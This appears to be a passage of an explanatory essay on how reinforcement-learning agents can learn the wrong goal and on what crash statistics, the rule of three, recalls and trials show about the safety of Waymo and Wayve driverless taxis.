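If an agent behaves consistently in unfamiliar situations, testers can work out its goal by giving it choices. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. Brown and Young then tested the agents with all 276 pairs of 24 objects, using 100 mazes for each pair.

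Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects. Yet when Brown and Young scored each object using three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second stage, even for features that the second stage did not reward. Testers who know only an agent's latest training task could therefore miss part of what it pursues.

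The preferences are harder to guess in advance. Brown and Young's agents tended to choose objects by shape more than by colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape in that test.

Another approach is to read the policy directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) replaces the neural network with a decision tree, a list of branching rules. The agent trained in a small grid where the goal and a patch of lava never moved. Its rules showed that it had not learned to look for the goal, and it got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. The study presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but getting stuck is a capability failure by Shah and colleagues' definition. Policies that drive from camera images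 are much harder to read this way.

Armstrong and colleagues used unrewarded images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved to generate two possible goals for their CoinRun agent. A person then looked at a pair of pictures and chose the right goal. After further training, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels, up from 59.13%. The result is hard for others to check because the algorithm is proprietary to their company.

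### Little evidence from physical robots

All of these reinforcement learning results come from games and simulators. They show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but not how often this happens on physical robots. Research on defences against adversaries has a similar gap. Many of the methods surveyed in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) were tested in simulators such as MuJoCo, which Gleave and colleagues also used. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains walking policies for humanoid robots against an adversary that disturbs the robot's sensor readings and motor commands. This adversary represents faulty hardware, not an opponent whose behaviour confuses the robot.

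The closest evidence from a physical robot comes from imitation learning. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a robot arm on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When they gave the arm the instruction for the second task but used the camera position from the first, it tended to carry out the first task. In training, the camera position had perfectly predicted the task, just as the end of the level had predicted where the coin was.

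The arm succeeded in only 20% of these mixed tests. Xing and colleagues then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. Success rose to 75%, and the arm stopped choosing its task by camera position. But variety helps only if it breaks the misleading link between camera position and task. In a simulated version, they increased the number of camera positions from two to ten while giving each task its own position, and one model's success rate fell to zero.

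A driving agent could learn a similar shortcut. For example, if the verge looked much the same along all of Wayve's 250-metre road, the car could have learned to keep a fixed distance from the verge instead of following the lane. Both policies would have earned the same reward there, and testing the car on the same road could not have shown which one it had learned.

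## From 250 metres of private road to taxis on public streets

In 2018, Wayve's car drove 250 metres of private road without help. Eight years later, the company's cars were carrying paying passengers through central London. The early test revealed little about driving on public streets, partly because the car met no traffic and drove such a short distance. A simple formula gives the most that a test of a given length without failures can prove, and it also applies to driverless taxis that have covered hundreds of millions of miles.

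### What a drive without failures can prove

Suppose a car fails at an average rate of λ times per metre, and one failure does not affect the chance of another. The chance of covering d metres without any failure is

e^(−λd)

If this chance is below 5% for some value of λ, a flawless drive is good evidence that the true rate is lower. The chance is exactly 5% when λd is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

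λ ≤ 3 / d

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 250 metres, the bound is 0.012 failures per metre, so Wayve's car probably needed help less than once every 83 metres. That distinguishes it from the policy that drove straight ahead, which needed help every 22.7 metres and had about one chance in 60,000 of completing the road without help. But a car that needs help every 100 metres would still succeed 8% of the time, so the test can't reliably distinguish such a car from one that needs help every 100 kilometres.

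The rule assumes a constant failure rate, so the test must cover the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as later use. The failures must be independent, and the policy must stay the same throughout. The result also can't be the best of several tests. A car that needs help every 83 metres on average has a 5% chance of completing a 250-metre run without help, but if a team tests ten such cars, there is a 40% chance that at least one will do so. Kendall and colleagues gave only their best result for each method, so even the 83-metre estimate may be too high.

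*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two deaths would raise it to 6.3.

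### How often people crash

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers takes fewer miles when the outcome is more common, but the human crash rate then depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Two sets of figures cover the streets where driverless taxis operate. One comes from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, which publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers. The other comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. Both sets exclude motorways and count vehicles rather than collisions, so a collision between two cars counts twice.

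| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Source of the rate | Miles without one needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash reported to the police | 4.06 | Teoh and colleagues | 0.7 million |
| Police-reported crash with an injury | 1.49 | Teoh and colleagues | 2 million |
| Crash with an injury, including an estimate of unreported ones | 3.77 | Waymo | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 1.61 | Waymo | 1.9 million |
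| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | Waymo | 14 million |
| Death, on all US roads | 0.0109 | Kalra and Paddock | 275 million |

The two figures for injury crashes differ by a factor of 2.5. Waymo raises the police figure because US drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, and this adjustment explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues averaged over whole urban areas, including their quieter suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For San Francisco, the human injury rate is 1.27 per million miles in Teoh and colleagues' figures and 6.71 in Waymo's.

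Waymo's weighting is reasonable, because a car that works in a busy city centre should be compared with people who drive there. But it also gives a model chosen by the company a large effect on how safe its cars appear.

### Wayve's supervised taxis

After 2018, some of Wayve's research replaced trial and error with recordings. In *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (2022), Hu, Corrado and colleagues trained a world model and a driving policy on recordings of an expert program driving in the CARLA simulator. In 2023, Wayve trained GAIA-1, a world model that generates driving videos but does not drive a car, on 4,700 hours of driving in London. That is nearly 19,000 times as long as the 15 minutes used in 2018.

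Wayve and Uber launched their public service in London on 3 September 2026 (Wayve, 2026). The cars are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es with sensors on all sides, and they can take passengers anywhere in the city except the airports. A safety driver sits behind the wheel. Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year supervised trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*).

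Two days before the launch, the operator briefly took control at a junction near Big Ben during a demonstration for the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. A Wayve manager said this was why the company was starting with safety operators. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London*, citing the magazine Autocar, reports that a car in Whitehall stopped behind a vehicle parked in the middle of the road, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue, and the safety driver had to steer round it.

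Calculating an intervention rate from these incidents would also require the distance driven. The incidents do show why the service's crash record will be a poor measure of how the cars would drive alone. If the driver prevents a collision, the record shows no crash, so it measures the person and the software together. Interventions are more informative, but, as in 2018, their number depends on how soon the driver chooses to step in.

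Neither company could give AFP a date for rides without a safety driver. Eastern Eye's later report, *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*, says the cars still had safety drivers and London's mayor was calling for a cap on the number of robotaxis. Outside the taxi market, Mercedes-Benz signed a deal in September to put Wayve's software into production cars within two years, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*.

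### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Much more evidence exists for Waymo, whose taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They covered this distance in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
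|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Chance alone could not plausibly explain so large a gap, even though three is a small number. A possible weakness is that Waymo relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and lists a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

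The choice of human benchmark does not explain all of Waymo's advantage either. Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 is still 55% below the lower human rate of 1.49. This comparison is biased against Waymo, because its figure includes every alleged injury, while the human figure includes only injuries reported to the police.

The reduction is much larger for some kinds of crash than for others. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against 404 expected for human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, against 93. But they had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against 169, and a car can do much less to prevent a crash when another vehicle drives into it.

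The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but they were not free of deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes a fatal crash in San Francisco and another in Arizona during that period, and a third in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, but the human rates also include drivers who were not at fault.

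If the first two were the only fatal crashes in those miles, the upper bound is 6.3 / 271.3 million, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. That is about twice the US death rate, but the US rate counts deaths while the bound counts vehicles involved, so a five-vehicle crash that kills one person counts as one death and five involvements. A fairer comparison is the rate for human drivers on similar streets, which is 2.2 fatal involvements per 100 million miles in Teoh and colleagues' data. The bound is just above that rate, so the record does not quite show that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

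### An independent count of the crashes

Waymo's employees chose the methods in the company's comparison, so an outside assessment is valuable. Teoh and colleagues studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They took human drivers' crashes from state police records, and Waymo supplied its own mileage.

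The main difficulty was that Waymo had to report almost any contact, such as a scrape in slow traffic, while people often don't report even quite serious damage. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. For driverless Waymo cars on public roads, the result depends a good deal on where they drew the line:

| Reports counted | Crashes | Per million miles |
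|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.4 |
| Those a person would have reported, or might have | 64 | 1.28 |
| Only those a person would clearly have reported | 25 | 0.5 |

The human rate is 4.06. Counting every report would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers, but its crash rate in the middle row is 68% lower than theirs. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction is 60% to 75%, which accounts only for chance variation, not mistakes of judgement.

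Those mistakes would have to be very large to reverse the result. Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 of the 372 crashes belonged in the count, more than three times as many as the researchers included. As a check, the researchers compared how often the police were involved, which across all companies was 68% of the clearly reportable crashes and 16% of those they excluded. Adding 16% of Waymo's excluded crashes would raise its rate to about 2.3, still well below the human rate of 4.06.

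Results for individual cities and crash types are less certain. Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, and it was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had just two reportable crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this figure is based on three crashes, and the data are consistent with anything from a 62% reduction to nearly four times the human rate.

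The injury figures also favour driverless cars because nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues say this may be a real benefit to the public, unless the extra traffic from empty taxis cancels it out.

They also point out that beating the average driver does not make a car safe, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. More than four fifths of the miles in Waymo's current comparison were driven after the period they studied, so the independent evidence covers a smaller fleet running older software.

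No similar comparison is possible for other companies because, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Cruise, which stopped its driverless service in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that people would or might have reported, but we can't calculate a crash rate without its mileage. Tesla, which runs robotaxis in Austin, must report crashes to NHTSA, but without mileage those reports can't show whether its cars crash more or less often than Waymo's or than people do.

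Crash counts can be misleading even for a single company. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times. The two years are not directly comparable, because Waymo drove many more miles in 2025 and NHTSA raised its threshold for reporting minor crashes in June of that year.

### Mistakes that crash rates miss

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 more, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in another 12, someone ran into a moving Waymo. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were usually too cautious.

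Excessive caution can cause a crash. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for motorways onto US 101, near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, just past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it safely, but after more than two minutes an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

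Stopping on a motorway can be dangerous, though the audit of reward functions treated a parked car as the safe alternative to a crash. Waymo's comparison can leave out crashes caused by such a stop, because it includes only those in which something touched a Waymo car.

In 2026, CNN investigated other mistakes that crash rates leave out. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises the main finding that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but often create new problems, such as disrupting emergency services. According to HeadTopics' *Waymo*, a Spanish summary, CNN reviewed about 1,200 crashes that Waymo had reported from January 2025 to April 2026. The cars were not at fault in most of them, and none of the crashes in which they seemed to be at fault caused an injury classed as serious.

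But CNN also used government records and social media videos to document hundreds of incidents in which Waymo's cars ran red lights, entered oncoming lanes, drove into crime scenes or ignored emergency road closures. In Austin, a passenger had to escape through the window after a car drove into floodwater. CNN did not measure how often such incidents happen per mile or how often human drivers do the same things, so its evidence doesn't contradict the crash rates. It does include errors that crash rates leave out, such as running a red light and hitting nobody, possibly by luck.

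### Recalls and repeated mistakes

The recalls show how hard such mistakes can be to correct. In the United States, a software update that fixes a safety defect can count as a recall, even if no car has to go to a garage. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. Schools documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing.

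Waymo finished updating its cars in November 2025 and announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles the following month. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the known violations happened after the update. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

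The rule of three also applies here, counting buses instead of metres. As a made-up example, suppose the cars wrongly passed one in 100 stopped buses before the update. To show that they now do better, they would have to meet about 300 stopped buses without a violation. Months without a citation are encouraging, but we don't know how many stopped buses the cars met, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

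Motorway roadworks caused a second series of failures. Waymo recalled 3,900 cars in June 2026 because they could enter closed construction zones, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone in California. The state then banned Waymo from its motorways, and the company stopped using motorways nationwide.

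Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for entering closed motorway lanes. The company was still working on a remedy, and said that these incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The other was for how its cars responded to hand signals. In the collision that led to this recall, a Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

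Three cars making the same mistake on the same day also violates the rule of three's assumption that failures are independent. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but cars that run the same software can all fail in the same unusual situation. A fleet may therefore have a low crash rate for years and then several failures at once. But because the software is shared, a successful correction reaches every car.

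The public evidence is not enough to sort these failures into reward misspecification, goal misgeneralisation and distribution shift. NHTSA's description of the school-bus defect includes cars that first slowed or stopped and then drove on, which suggests that at least some of them had detected the bus. The software may have been wrong about when the car could go, or may have lost track of the bus's signals. Deciding between these explanations would require the software's internal records.

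### What the taxis learned from

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo combined imitation with reinforcement learning to train a policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities. The imitation part rewarded the policy for matching the human drivers, and the reinforcement learning part, which used simulation, penalised collisions and leaving the road.

Imitation alone worked well in ordinary situations, where the recordings contained many examples. In the hardest test situations, the combined method reduced failures by over 38%. As in spiced self-play, the rewards could guide the policy where the recordings did not. But the researchers tested their policy in simulation, so the paper does not establish what controlled Waymo's taxis.

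More recently, Waymo has described a system with three parts: a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator that creates situations for it and a Critic that judges how well it drives. All three use the same large underlying model, according to *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a set of independent notes on the company's publications. The Simulator and Critic could supply what reinforcement learning needs, but they are also useful for testing, so it is unclear from their presence how much of the Driver's skill comes from trial and error.

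UA.News describes Wayve's system as using artificial intelligence, GPS maps and sensors, without the highly detailed local maps or fixed driving rules of more traditional systems. It also says the system learns from experience, which could mean imitation, reinforcement learning or both.

Neither service therefore tests learning from limited data. Waymo's researchers used more than 100,000 miles of human driving for a single paper, while the 2018 car practised for 195.5 metres. It would be wrong to conclude from a taxi driving well that 15 minutes of practice was nearly enough, or from a taxi entering a construction zone that reinforcement learning was to blame.

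### Support outside the policy

A driverless taxi also depends on equipment, rules and people that the earlier experiments mostly lacked. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If glare blinds a camera, another sensor may still detect the vehicle ahead. Riedmiller's car and Wayve's 2018 car had only one source of information about where the road was, so an error in that source could directly cause a steering error.

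Operating limits keep a car away from conditions it can't yet handle. Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, and the company took them off motorways again throughout the United States in November 2026. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin recently began running until 11 pm instead of 10 pm, and Elon Musk said the company was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see at night. Such limits reduce distribution shift only if the car stays within them, and the Waymo that stopped on US 101 had entered a road it was not supposed to use.

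The limits also affect how far a safety record applies. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. And 41% of the Waymo crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'. Waymo's taxis may do more of their driving at night, so showing that they are worse then would require the mileage in each condition.

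Waymo also employs remote assistants who can help when a car is uncertain what to do, so the crash rate reflects the whole service, including those staff, even though nobody sits in the driver's seat. Wayve's safety driver, by contrast, had to react within a second or two during early training. A remote assistant is more useful when the car can detect its own uncertainty and wait somewhere safe. The assistant is of little help if the car misclassifies a closed lane as open and detects no uncertainty.

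Companies and regulators keep monitoring the cars after they enter service. Reports of school-bus violations led to a software update, and further reports led NHTSA to question whether the update had worked. Teoh and colleagues want companies to publish their mileage by month and location, separating supervised from driverless miles. Researchers could then measure crash rates as fleets reach new cities, without reading hundreds of crash descriptions.
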